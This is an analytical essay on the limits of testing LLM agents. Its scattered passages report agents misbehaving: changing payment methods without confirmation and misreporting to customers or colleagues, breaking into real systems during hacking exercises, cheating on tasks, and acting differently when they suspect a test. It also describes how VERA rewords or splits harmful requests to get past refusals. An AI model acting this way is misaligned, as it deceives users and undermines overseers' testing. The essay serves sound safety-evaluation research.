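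Developers can learn from how agents behave in use, which is a good reason to release them gradually, with limited permissions and close monitoring, but a weaker reason to release them quickly. Like test evidence, this experience applies mainly to the version people were using, and a new model can make six months of it doubtful. Someone also has to notice what went wrong, which took developers months in several of the 2026 incidents, and the failures may harm people who never chose to use the agent.

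Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to Huamani and Chan that AI companies should judge success as airlines do, by punctuality and years without a crash. Airlines learn a great deal from ordinary flights, partly because they fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so lessons from one flight usually still apply to the next.

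## Why every course an agent might take cannot be tested

Even if firms released agents more slowly, they could never test everything an agent might do, because the number of possible courses of action grows too fast with the length of the task. Ordinary software can't be tested completely either, but people trust it after a limited number of tests. The methods that justify this trust work less well on agents.

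### Counting the cases

If an agent can choose among b actions at each of T steps, there are bᵀ possible sequences of actions, because each step multiplies the number of sequences by b. A workflow with four options at each of three steps has 4³ = 64 sequences, which a tester could run in an afternoon. An agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of 50 steps has 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵. A computer that had tried a billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶.

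Agents in use can have dozens of tools and make dozens of tool calls in a single run. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a testing system that gave several popular agents access to 72 tool functions for services such as email, payments and code hosting. At least half of the runs took 11 or more tool calls, and about one in twenty took 38 or more.

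| System | Choices per step | Steps | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple workflow | 4 | 3 | 64 |
| Median run in VERA's tests | 72 | 11 | About 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Agent on a long task | 20 | 50 | About 10⁶⁵ |
| Long run in VERA's tests | 72 | 38 | About 4 × 10⁷⁰ |

The table counts only which tool the agent uses at each step. An email tool can send any text to any address. If each of 20 tools had just 100 different uses, the agent would have 2,000 choices per step and about 10¹⁶⁵ sequences over 50 steps. The result of each call can vary too, because a web page or another agent's reply may contain anything.

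Most of these sequences are absurd, such as opening the same file fifty times to fix a login bug, but excluding them would still leave too many to test. With only two sensible actions at each step, 50 steps allow about 10¹⁵ sequences. Testers also can't safely exclude a sequence just because it looks absurd. Few people would have thought to check whether an agent inventing example tasks for web pages would send the police a false tip about a murder.

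Running a sequence once isn't enough either, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and repeated each task four times. On the shop tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of runs. It succeeded all four times on 58% of the tasks and at least once on 92%, so on about a third of them it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Some of this variation probably came from the simulated customer, which was also a language model.

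Programmers call a test "flaky" if it passes one day and fails the next although nobody has changed the program. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares tests of agents to flaky tests. When an agent fails, its developers may not be able to tell a real defect from an unlucky sample or a change in the agent's environment. Fixing the random choices would make the test repeatable, but the test would then cover only one of the paths the agent might take with customers.

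### How engineers test ordinary software

Nobody tests ordinary software exhaustively either. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers (whole numbers stored as 32 ones and zeros) has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. People still have good reason to trust such programs, so it would be unfair to demand exhaustive testing of agents. The more serious problem is that people can infer less about untested cases from a test of an agent than from a test of ordinary software.

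To test a program, engineers usually start by grouping inputs that it should treat alike. For a program that adds two numbers, the groups might be two positive numbers, one positive and one negative, any pair that includes zero, and pairs whose sum is too large to store. One or two tests from each group and a few at the boundaries are normally enough, because the program handles 5 + 7 in the same way as 6 + 7, which an engineer can check by reading the code.

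Nobody can read a language model in this way, so nobody knows which inputs it treats alike. Take the refund agent from the previous section. One customer writes that she has sent back one of two shirts, and another writes that he has posted back the half of his order that didn't fit. A person would see that the two cases are the same, but the agent might refund one shirt for her and the whole order for him. VERA exploits this sensitivity to wording by rewording a harmful request, or splitting it into smaller parts, when an agent refuses it. Feng, Lin and colleagues credit this with getting past refusals that would have stopped a single fixed prompt.

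Code coverage, another standard method, measures the share of a program's lines, or of its branches (the alternative paths it can take), that the tests have run. If no test has reached the lines that handle an expired card, the measurement shows the gap. Coverage is still worth measuring for an agent's harness, which is ordinary software. But most of the agent's decisions come from the model, which does much the same multiplications whether it is refunding a customer or emptying a database. A few harmless runs could therefore cover almost all of the harness's loop without showing anything about what the agent does under pressure.

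For programs with many settings, engineers use combinatorial testing. An online shop might support three browsers, three languages, three payment methods and three delivery options, which makes 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, such as each browser with each payment method. This finds most faults if they depend on only one or two settings. An agent's mistake may depend on a longer chain of events, such as a password it read at step 3, a failed login at step 20 and an impatient message from the user at step 35. The order of these events may also matter.

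Testers also have less control over an agent than over an ordinary program, because the agent chooses its own steps. To see how an adding program handles a sum that is too large, they enter two large numbers. To see what an agent does with somebody else's access key, they can leave a key in a file and make the normal login fail, but the agent may never open the file. A test script that relies on the agent opening the file at step 4 is useless if the agent does something else at step 3.

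In *Beyond Component Testing*, a survey of 262 papers, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) consider conventional tests necessary but argue that testing an agent's parts isn't enough to show how the whole agent will behave. For example, a refund agent's memory and payment tool could each pass every test, and the agent could still refund the wrong person by using an order number it remembered from the previous customer.

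### When the result is right and the route is wrong

A test also needs an oracle, a means of deciding whether the behaviour was right. Addition can be checked with a second calculator, but an agent's task may have many acceptable answers, and even a correct final result doesn't show that every step the agent took was allowed.

Cao and colleagues describe a run in which the model Kimi-K2-Thinking served a simulated airline customer who wanted to move a flight to the next day and have the refund go to a travel certificate. The airline's system rejected the certificate, so the agent switched to the customer's gift card without asking, although the rules required explicit confirmation. It also told the customer that one flight left at 5 pm, but the booking system listed 11 pm. The benchmark gave the agent full marks because the final booking in the database, including the gift card, matched the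 expected result.

In another run, a customer claimed to be a Gold member, but GPT-5 looked up her record and found an ordinary membership. It then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that still described her as a Gold member. The benchmark also counted this run as a success, because the agent had looked up the record and changed nothing. A colleague who trusted the summary might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

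Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to check every run for violations, such as breaking the airline's rules, misstating them, or claiming an action the agent had not taken. On the airline tasks, the share of successes with at least one violation ranged from about 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3. Excluding these successes moved Mistral-Large-3 from above Kimi-K2-Thinking to below it on the shop tasks.

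These percentages combine serious and minor violations, so a wrong statement about free baggage counts as much as an unauthorised payment. GPT-5 also judged its own runs as well as those of competing models. The researchers checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and agreed with about 95% of the judgements, which suggests there were few false alarms. But they didn't check the runs GPT-5 had passed, so their review can't show how many violations it missed.

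Checking only the result can also penalise an agent for something it was allowed to do. In one case, the airline's rules forbade changing a customer's cheap ticket but allowed a new booking, so GPT-5 offered to book her a new flight. She accepted, but the simulation ended before GPT-5 could book it. GPT-5 got full marks only because of this, as the benchmark would have counted any new booking as a failure.

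Checking the route an agent took requires rules to compare it with. An airline has a written policy, but someone who asks an agent to tidy up an inbox probably doesn't. Mirto and colleagues give "escalate appropriately" as an example of a goal that depends too much on context to be specified like an ordinary software requirement. A person could judge each run individually, but Huo and colleagues note that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. In practice, other language models do much of the reading, and they also make mistakes.

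### No agreed point at which to stop

According to Huo and colleagues, there is no widely accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough. Teams use their own judgement, for example by testing unusual cases, sampling trajectories, grouping similar requests, or deciding what failure rate they can tolerate. This makes it hard to compare two agents that have both "passed testing".

Code coverage is easy to interpret because the program has a known number of lines. It isn't obvious what to count for an agent. With 20 tools there are 400 possible pairs of consecutive calls, so a team could try to observe every pair. But seeing the agent read a file and then send an email is little evidence that it will send the right file to the right person. If the team also counts which file, which person and what the email says, the measure becomes more informative, but there are again too many combinations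 to cover.

A firm with a sensible list of situations to test must still decide how many times to repeat each one. The number depends on how rare a failure it needs to detect, so a firm that handles refunds may reasonably choose a different number from one that handles medical records.

Research effort is also uneven. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues surveyed, 105 were mainly about how agents behave in evaluations, and only 14 were about whether the evidence stays valid over time. These counts don't account for quality, and a few good papers could matter more than many weak ones. Research cited by Huo and colleagues found that only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects check qualities such as security, privacy or performance.

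### What formal verification can still prove

Mathematical proof might cover every case even if testing can't, as model checking did for some rule-based agents. Researchers have shown that verification is hard or impossible in general for several kinds of system related to LLM agents. Some things about an agent can still be proved, though people sometimes cite these results as if nothing could.

The basic question about a neural network is whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that answering this question is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. It is easy to check whether a particular input is bad, but no known method finds a bad input quickly in every case. Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations to consider. A common type of unit outputs its input if that is positive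 and zero otherwise, so n such units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Verification tools can skip many combinations and do succeed on some networks, because a problem that is hard in the worst case may be manageable in a particular one.

Language models are usually transformers, a type of network that relates each word in a text to the others. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines the problem of deciding whether a given transformer accepts any input at all. For the idealised transformers that theorists usually study, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for all of them. With arithmetic of limited precision, as on a real computer, the problem becomes decidable but can still be NEXPTIME-hard, which means that no method can solve every case quickly. These results are about encoders, which turn a text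 into a representation, while most chatbots and agents use a related design that generates text.

An agent also runs its model repeatedly. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied whether a network only four units wide, whose output becomes its next input, can ever reach a forbidden state. This problem is NP-complete with a modest limit on the number of steps, NEXP-complete if the limit can be exponentially large relative to the problem's description, and undecidable with no limit. The proof shows that such a network can imitate any computer program, so a method that verified all of these networks could also predict whether any given program ever stops, which is known to be impossible.

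As with the growth of bᵀ, the trouble comes more from the number of steps than from the size of the network. But the comparison with LLM agents is loose. The network stores a program's entire memory in the digits of a few exact numbers, which real chips can't do, and it receives no new information while it runs. An agent with limited memory, a step limit and a finite environment has only finitely many possible runs, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but that doesn't help in practice when there are 10⁶⁵ runs to check.

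Groups of agents are hard to verify even without neural networks. If each agent can be in one of ten states, 20 agents have 10²⁰ joint states. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) shows that for one class of systems, a result checked for a certain number of agents (the cutoff) also holds for any larger number. The method assumes that the number of agents stays fixed during a run.

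*Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) examines systems that agents can join and leave while the system is running, as drones might in a swarm. It proves that verifying such systems is undecidable in general, even though all the agents follow the same simple rules. It also identifies one class of systems for which verification is decidable and gives a partial method for another. In one example, each train has only three states, and a controller must ensure that no more than one train is in a tunnel at a time, however many arrive. LLM agents that create temporary sub-agents form similarly open systems, and each agent is far more complicated than one of these trains.

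#### Proving limits around the model

It is much easier to prove something about the harness, the layer of software that decides which of the model's requests to carry out. Suppose the refund agent's harness keeps a running total, S, of the money refunded that day. It approves a refund of r pounds only if r is positive and at most 100, and S + r is at most 500. After approving a refund, it adds r to S. The claim is that S never exceeds 500.

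At the start of the day S is 0, so the claim holds. If it holds before a request, it also holds afterwards, because the harness either refuses, which leaves S unchanged, or approves, which it does only if the new total, S + r, is at most 500. The claim therefore holds after any number of requests. The proof assumes nothing about the model, which may ask for anything in any order, so it still holds when the supplier releases a new model.

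The proof depends on the harness working as described. If two requests arrive together, the harness might check both before adding either to the total and so exceed the limit. A similar timing error froze Remote Agent, and a model checker is good at finding such errors in a small program. The proof would also be irrelevant if the agent could pay out money another way, such as through a tool that the harness doesn't control or with a leaked password for the payment system.

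The proof also does not show that refunds go to customers who deserve them. An agent could give £500 to five fraudsters and refuse everyone else without breaking the rule. Simple rules like this can limit amounts, folders, addresses and numbers of attempts, but many things people want from an agent, such as honest reports, are much harder to express as a rule that software can check.

Some requirements can be checked while the agent is running even if nobody can prove them beforehand. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) applies a model checker to the parts of a system for which model checking is decidable and uses monitors for the rest. A monitor follows only the trajectory that happens, so the number of alternatives doesn't matter. However, it may detect a violation only after the harm is done.

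### VERA's attempt at systematic testing

VERA, which Feng, Lin and colleagues presented in July 2026, is designed to choose tests more systematically, since testing can't be exhaustive. Most earlier safety tests used cases that experts designed in advance, which are laborious to update as agents change. VERA automates this work in three stages.

1. An AI program reads research papers and sorts what it finds into risks, attack methods and environments. It adds a new category only if at least five papers or attack scenarios support it. From about 800 papers it produced 124 risks (such as leaking passwords), 77 attack methods and 30 environments (such as email).
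2. A language model combines one item of each type into a specific harmful outcome. It then prepares the starting conditions and writes a short program, the verifier, that determines whether the outcome occurred.
3. The agent runs in an isolated copy of services such as email and banking. A second AI system plays the user for up to ten turns and changes its approach according to what the agent does.

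The second stage is a form of combinatorial testing. The three lists allow 124 × 77 × 30 = 286,440 combinations. VERA sampled ten environments for each pair of risk and attack method, then removed combinations that made no sense or repeated others. That left 39,078 goals, from which it built 1,600 complete scenarios. A tester can therefore say which combinations of risk and attack the tests include, but not which of the agent's possible paths they cover.

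The verifier addresses the oracle problem by checking first what has changed in the isolated services and, failing that, the tool calls. It relies on the agent's words only when the words themselves are the harm, as with a leaked password. An agent that sends the money and then says it refused therefore doesn't pass.

Each scenario has three versions: a harmless one, one in which the attacker controls only the user's messages, and one in which the attacker can also insert text into tool results. The researchers tested four agents with models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

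| Agent | Legitimate task completed | Attack through user's messages succeeded | Attack through messages and tool results succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.1% | 95.2% | 93.1% |
| Codex | 69.1% | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| Hermes | 74.8% | 93.4% | 97.8% |
| OpenClaw | 58.0% | 82.8% | 89.1% |
| Average | 70.5% | 90.6% | 93.9% |

These alarming figures measure how often attacks succeed when a persistent attacker, who can see the agent's tool calls, has up to ten turns to cause a particular harm. They don't mean that agents misbehave nine times out of ten in ordinary use. Feng, Lin and colleagues also treat the gap of about 20 points between the harmless tasks and the first kind of attack as a measure of how much the adaptive attacker helps. That comparison is unconvincing because, as they point out elsewhere, an agent has to do everything right to complete a task, while one mistake is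 enough for an attack to succeed.

VERA also doesn't test for much of what went wrong in 2026. Nobody was attacking the agents that broke into Hugging Face or the one that deleted PocketOS's data. When VERA runs its scenarios without an attacker, it checks whether the agent finished the task, not whether it did something harmful that nobody had asked for. Each verifier checks for one harm that somebody has already thought of, so an agent being checked for leaking a password could delete the mailbox instead and pass. VERA takes its risks from published papers, which will tend to lag behind new products.

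VERA may also make errors in the other direction. Language models wrote its verifiers, and the researchers acknowledge that the verifier or the starting conditions may sometimes be to blame when a harmless task fails. If the attacking system reports that it has failed, VERA records a failure without running the verifier, so it could miss an attack that worked without the attacking system noticing.

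### Giving the agent fewer choices

The other approach is to make the agent easier to test. In the formula bᵀ, the number of steps matters more than the number of tools. Halving the tools from 20 to 10 reduces 10⁶⁵ sequences to 10⁵⁰, while halving the steps from 50 to 25 reduces them to about 3 × 10³². An agent with five tools and ten steps has about 9.8 million sequences, few enough for a computer to go through but still a lot for anyone to judge.

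Dividing a long task into stages helps in a similar way. Five stages of ten steps, with 20 tools available at each step, have about 5 × 10¹³ possible sequences in total, provided that each stage depends only on a fixed set of results from the one before. If an agent can pass free text to the next stage, it can also pass on a mistake or an attacker's instruction, and testing the stages separately would miss the combined effect.

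Narrower permissions reduce the choices within each tool. "Run the project's tests" allows far fewer actions than "run any command", and "refund this order" allows fewer than "make a payment". Which tools a firm removes also matters, because ten tools that only look things up add more possible sequences of actions than one that deletes files, but usually less danger. Lookup tools can still cause harm, since a web page can contain an attacker's instructions and a search query can reveal a customer's private details.

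*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes constrained tool use among the main defences for agents. It recommends stricter safeguards where harm would be irreversible, as in healthcare, than where a person can easily check the result. That seems sensible, but someone has to work out which tools an agent doesn't need.

A refund agent could manage with three tools: one to look up an order, one to refund up to £100 and one to pass the case to a member of staff. Over six steps, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences of tool calls. Customers can still write anything they like, so the firm couldn't test every conversation, but it would know every kind of action the agent could take. With only these tools, the agent couldn't exchange a shirt, correct an address or chase a missing parcel. Staff would have to handle those requests, which may be the work the firm had hoped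 to save.

Such restrictions would probably do more harm in programming. Huo and colleagues note that agents often need more than 40 steps to resolve an issue in a software project. A limit of ten tool calls would have cut short at least half of the runs in VERA's tests, though many of those were attacks, so stopping them would have done no harm. Some restrictions could even make an agent less reliable. For example, a coding agent that can't run commands can't run the tests that would reveal its mistakes.

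Feng, Lin and colleagues suspect that usefulness and safety conflict more generally, because the abilities that make an agent useful, such as following instructions closely and combining tools flexibly, also help an attacker. In their tests, the agents that completed more legitimate tasks were also easier to attack through the user's messages. But they tested only four agents, and technical failures lowered OpenClaw's scores on both measures. They also didn't vary the number of tools, so their results can't show how much safety a firm would gain, or how much work it would lose, by removing one.

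A firm that knows every step of a job in advance can build a workflow and test each step. Agents are most attractive for jobs whose steps nobody can list beforehand, such as finding the cause of an unfamiliar bug. For these jobs, it is also hardest to predict which tools the agent won't need.

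## What a limited number of tests can show

A firm that can't test everything an agent might do can still estimate how often the agent fails by testing a sample of its work. A modest sample is enough to find common failures, but ruling out rare ones takes far more runs than most firms could afford. The results hold only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing, p, on every run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% failure rate has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so that result is good reason to think an agent's failure rate is below 1%.

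To find the bound for any number of clean runs, set the chance of a clean record to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. After n runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Agent time at ten hours a run |
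|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 3,400 years |

A developer running a thousand agents at once could finish the 34 years of testing in under two weeks, but it would still have to pay for the computing and judge 30,000 results.

The bound can also be wrong. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 3/n has a 5% chance of showing no failures in n runs, so one in twenty testers of such agents would be falsely reassured. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a firm would need over 50% more runs to reach the same target.

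If the refund agent from the earlier sections had passed all 800 of its runs, the rule would give an upper bound of 0.375% on its failure rate. A firm that handles 2,000 refunds a day still couldn't rule out seven bad refunds a day. That bound also assumes 800 independent runs, but the firm had tested 80 scenarios ten times each. If the agent always handles a given scenario in the same way, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3/80, or almost 4%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between.

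Firms can also mislead themselves by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose a developer wants 3,000 clean runs in a row, and each time the agent fails, the developer makes a small fix and restarts the count. If the true failure rate is one in a thousand and none of the fixes helps, each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching 3,000. After 14 attempts, the developer is more likely than not to have reached it, even though the agent still fails as often as it did at the start.

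### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Engineers knew about this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. A typical target for such software is no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

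They also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls as testers find and fix bugs, but this still required far too much testing. The other was to run several separately written versions of a program together, so that one version's mistake would not matter. That works well if the versions fail independently, but no feasible experiment could confirm that they do at such low failure rates.

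Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, partly by calculating how likely a system that has not failed is to keep running without failure. If a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s failure-free hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten.

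Someone with evidence besides the tests can reasonably be more optimistic. Aircraft engineers can read an aircraft's software, prove that parts of it have certain properties and consult the records of similar systems. Developers of LLM agents have less evidence of this kind, because they can't read a model the way engineers read a program, and the previous model's record may not apply to the new one.

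### Six runs in 141,006

A popular agent might do a million runs a day. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million means an average of one failure a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of uses times the failure rate.

Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests and found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500.

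At this rate, a thousand tests would have about a 4% chance of showing at least one break-in (1 − (1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰⁰⁰). A 95% chance would take about 70,000 runs, or 80 years of agent time at ten hours each. Ten hours is a reasonable assumption because Anthropic later reported that the incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. At the same rate, a million runs a day would produce about 43 break-ins daily. A problem as common as the one the UK AI Security Institute found in ten of its 122 runs would probably have shown up within 35 runs.

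The figure of one in 23,500 is imprecise because it is based on only six incidents. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend from about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000. The runs weren't all independent, because in four of the six incidents the agent was attempting the same task and attacked the same company. Counting those four as one incident gives a rate of one in 47,000.

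This clustering also affects how testers should allocate a limited number of tests. The four break-ins all came from one exercise, whose target shared its name with a real company. Repeating that faulty exercise a few times might have exposed the problem, while running a thousand other exercises a hundred times each might never have done so. The 4% calculation assumes that the thousand tests come from the same mix of tasks as Anthropic's.

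Anthropic found the fourth incident later, which brought the number of runs to seven. Its wider search covered 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, almost three thousand times lower than the July rate. Neither rate is a basis for predicting how often an agent that books meetings will break into a company's systems.

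The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* calculates its results three times, first counting only harmful answers, then adding answers that should have been refusals, and finally adding gibberish. A firm that counts only completed break-ins will report a lower rate than one that also counts attempts.

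### Comparing two versions

Developers often want to know whether one version of an agent is safer than another, and finding out takes even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 runs of each version. For rates of one and two in 10,000, the tester needs about 235,000 runs of each.

Anthropic faced such a choice when it trained Claude Mythos 5, the model that later published a malicious package during a test. One version practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. A second version, trained without these tasks, did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

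Anthropic now thinks that removing those tasks from training was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour. At the time, the company also had weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy, so the decision wasn't careless. But a difference too small for the tests to detect could still matter a great deal once many people were using the model.

### When the agent suspects a test

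Extra test runs provide less evidence if the agent behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 300 of 3,000 clean runs then provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound on the rate of dangerous behaviour rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Testers rarely know how many tests the agent has recognised.

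In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

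The problem has persisted in later models. GPT-6.2 Astra, released more than a year later, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor.

Anthropic's hacking incidents suggest that an agent that suspects a test can behave worse than it would in use, although one might expect it to behave better. While it attacked real systems, Mythos 5 kept returning to the idea that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up, but it has since withdrawn part of that judgement because it found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

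To investigate this, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as often as before. It dropped the original plan only when the output included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet.

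These replays have their own weaknesses. They start partway through a run in which the model has already misbehaved, and other language models graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the faulty exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The automated system running the exercise was trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised all three rates. In every harmful run, the model had said, correctly this time, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. So it isn't clear whether the newer models would do the same to a real company.

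A tester could make the exercise more convincing by using the real internet, as the UK institute did, but then the agent's mistakes can affect strangers. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that combined signs of reality with an impossible task, and it saw no sign of behaviour this serious in its checks before release. It has since added such exercises to its standard tests. This should help with the next impossible hacking task, but Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

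### Longer tasks and METR's suite

Tests also become less informative as agents take on longer tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a skilled person 16 hours or more, so METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Even if an agent completed all five, its failure rate on such tasks could be as high as 45% by the same 95% standard. (The shortcut 3/n gives 60% because it is inaccurate for samples this small.)

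Cheating adds further uncertainty. METR's estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as successes makes a model that is good at finding shortcuts appear able to do very long tasks. Treating them as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly had no shortcut been available. With either method, it is difficult to tell how often the model does long tasks properly, which is what a buyer would want to know.

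New long tasks take a lot of work to write, and somebody has to measure how long people take to complete them. A team that needed 300 clean runs of week-long tasks would also have to decide whether each result was acceptable, and reading the full record of one run could take days.

### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

If a failure is too rare to appear in tests, researchers can try to predict its frequency from less extreme cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by measuring how close each test came to failure. They estimate the chance that a question will produce a particular bad answer, either by asking it many times or by calculating the probability directly from the model. A question with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer usually looks safe when asked once, but that probability still helps predict how often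 rarer failures will occur.

The method then examines how the worst questions change as the sample grows. In simplified form:

1. Estimate p, the chance of the bad behaviour, for each question in the test set.
2. Take the ten questions with the highest p and convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such questions are, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of questions that users will ask.

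Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100 chance. The line then predicts a chance of about one in ten for the riskiest of 10,000 questions, and about one in three for the riskiest of 100,000. A tester who saw no harmful answers to the first 1,000 questions would have had little evidence that the risk was growing so quickly.

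Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across a wider range of settings. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical model did so in 72%. An underestimate might lead a developer to release something dangerous, whereas an overestimate can waste effort.

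Jones and colleagues also tested for actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions, and again made fairly accurate forecasts. But these tests were multiple-choice questions, and a model might behave differently when it has tools and hours to use them. They also assumed that users' questions would resemble the test questions, and checked their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. They suggest that the same trend could extend to billions of questions, but this hasn't been tested.

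Running time is another obstacle to testing agents. A model can answer a short question a hundred times quickly, but a hundred ten-hour runs of each of a thousand tasks would take over a century of agent time. Small changes in wording can also greatly alter the result. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a harmful request without changing its meaning could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate probability for one wording may therefore poorly predict how often customers who word the request differently will get a harmful answer.

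#### Making rare failures common enough to count

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead alter a copy of the model so that it produces the failure more often, and then correct for the change. If the altered copy produces a particular failing output 10,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. In general, each failing output y gets the weight p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is its probability under the original model and q(y) is its probability under the altered one. The average weight across all samples from the altered copy, counting those that don't fail as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate.

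They used this method to estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for the rarest events, even counting the computation needed to alter the model. But because the weights multiply at every word, small differences can grow into huge errors over a long output. The altered copy might also produce one kind of failure and miss others that are more common in the original.

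So far, Yang and colleagues have tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading agents. The method needs access to the model's internals, a fixed prompt and a definition of the failure. A developer could use it to estimate how often an agent will delete a database in a given situation, but not to find out which failures to look for.

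#### Failures of a new kind

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. The method comes from counting animal species. If many species have appeared only once in a survey, there are probably more to find. Likewise, if 40 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the chance that the next run brings a new kind is about 40/1,000, or 4%.

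Their version also lets the developer check the bound after every run and stop as soon as it is low enough, without the false reassurance that comes from waiting for a lucky streak. They compare the method to a gambler betting that new kinds of failure have become rare. Until they have, the odds are against the gambler, who is unlikely to become rich. A large enough fortune is therefore good evidence that new kinds of failure are now rare.

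The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had helped identify 538 kinds of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Using a cheap automated judge for most of the labelling reduced the number of carefully checked labels to 896 but increased the number of sessions to 8,943.

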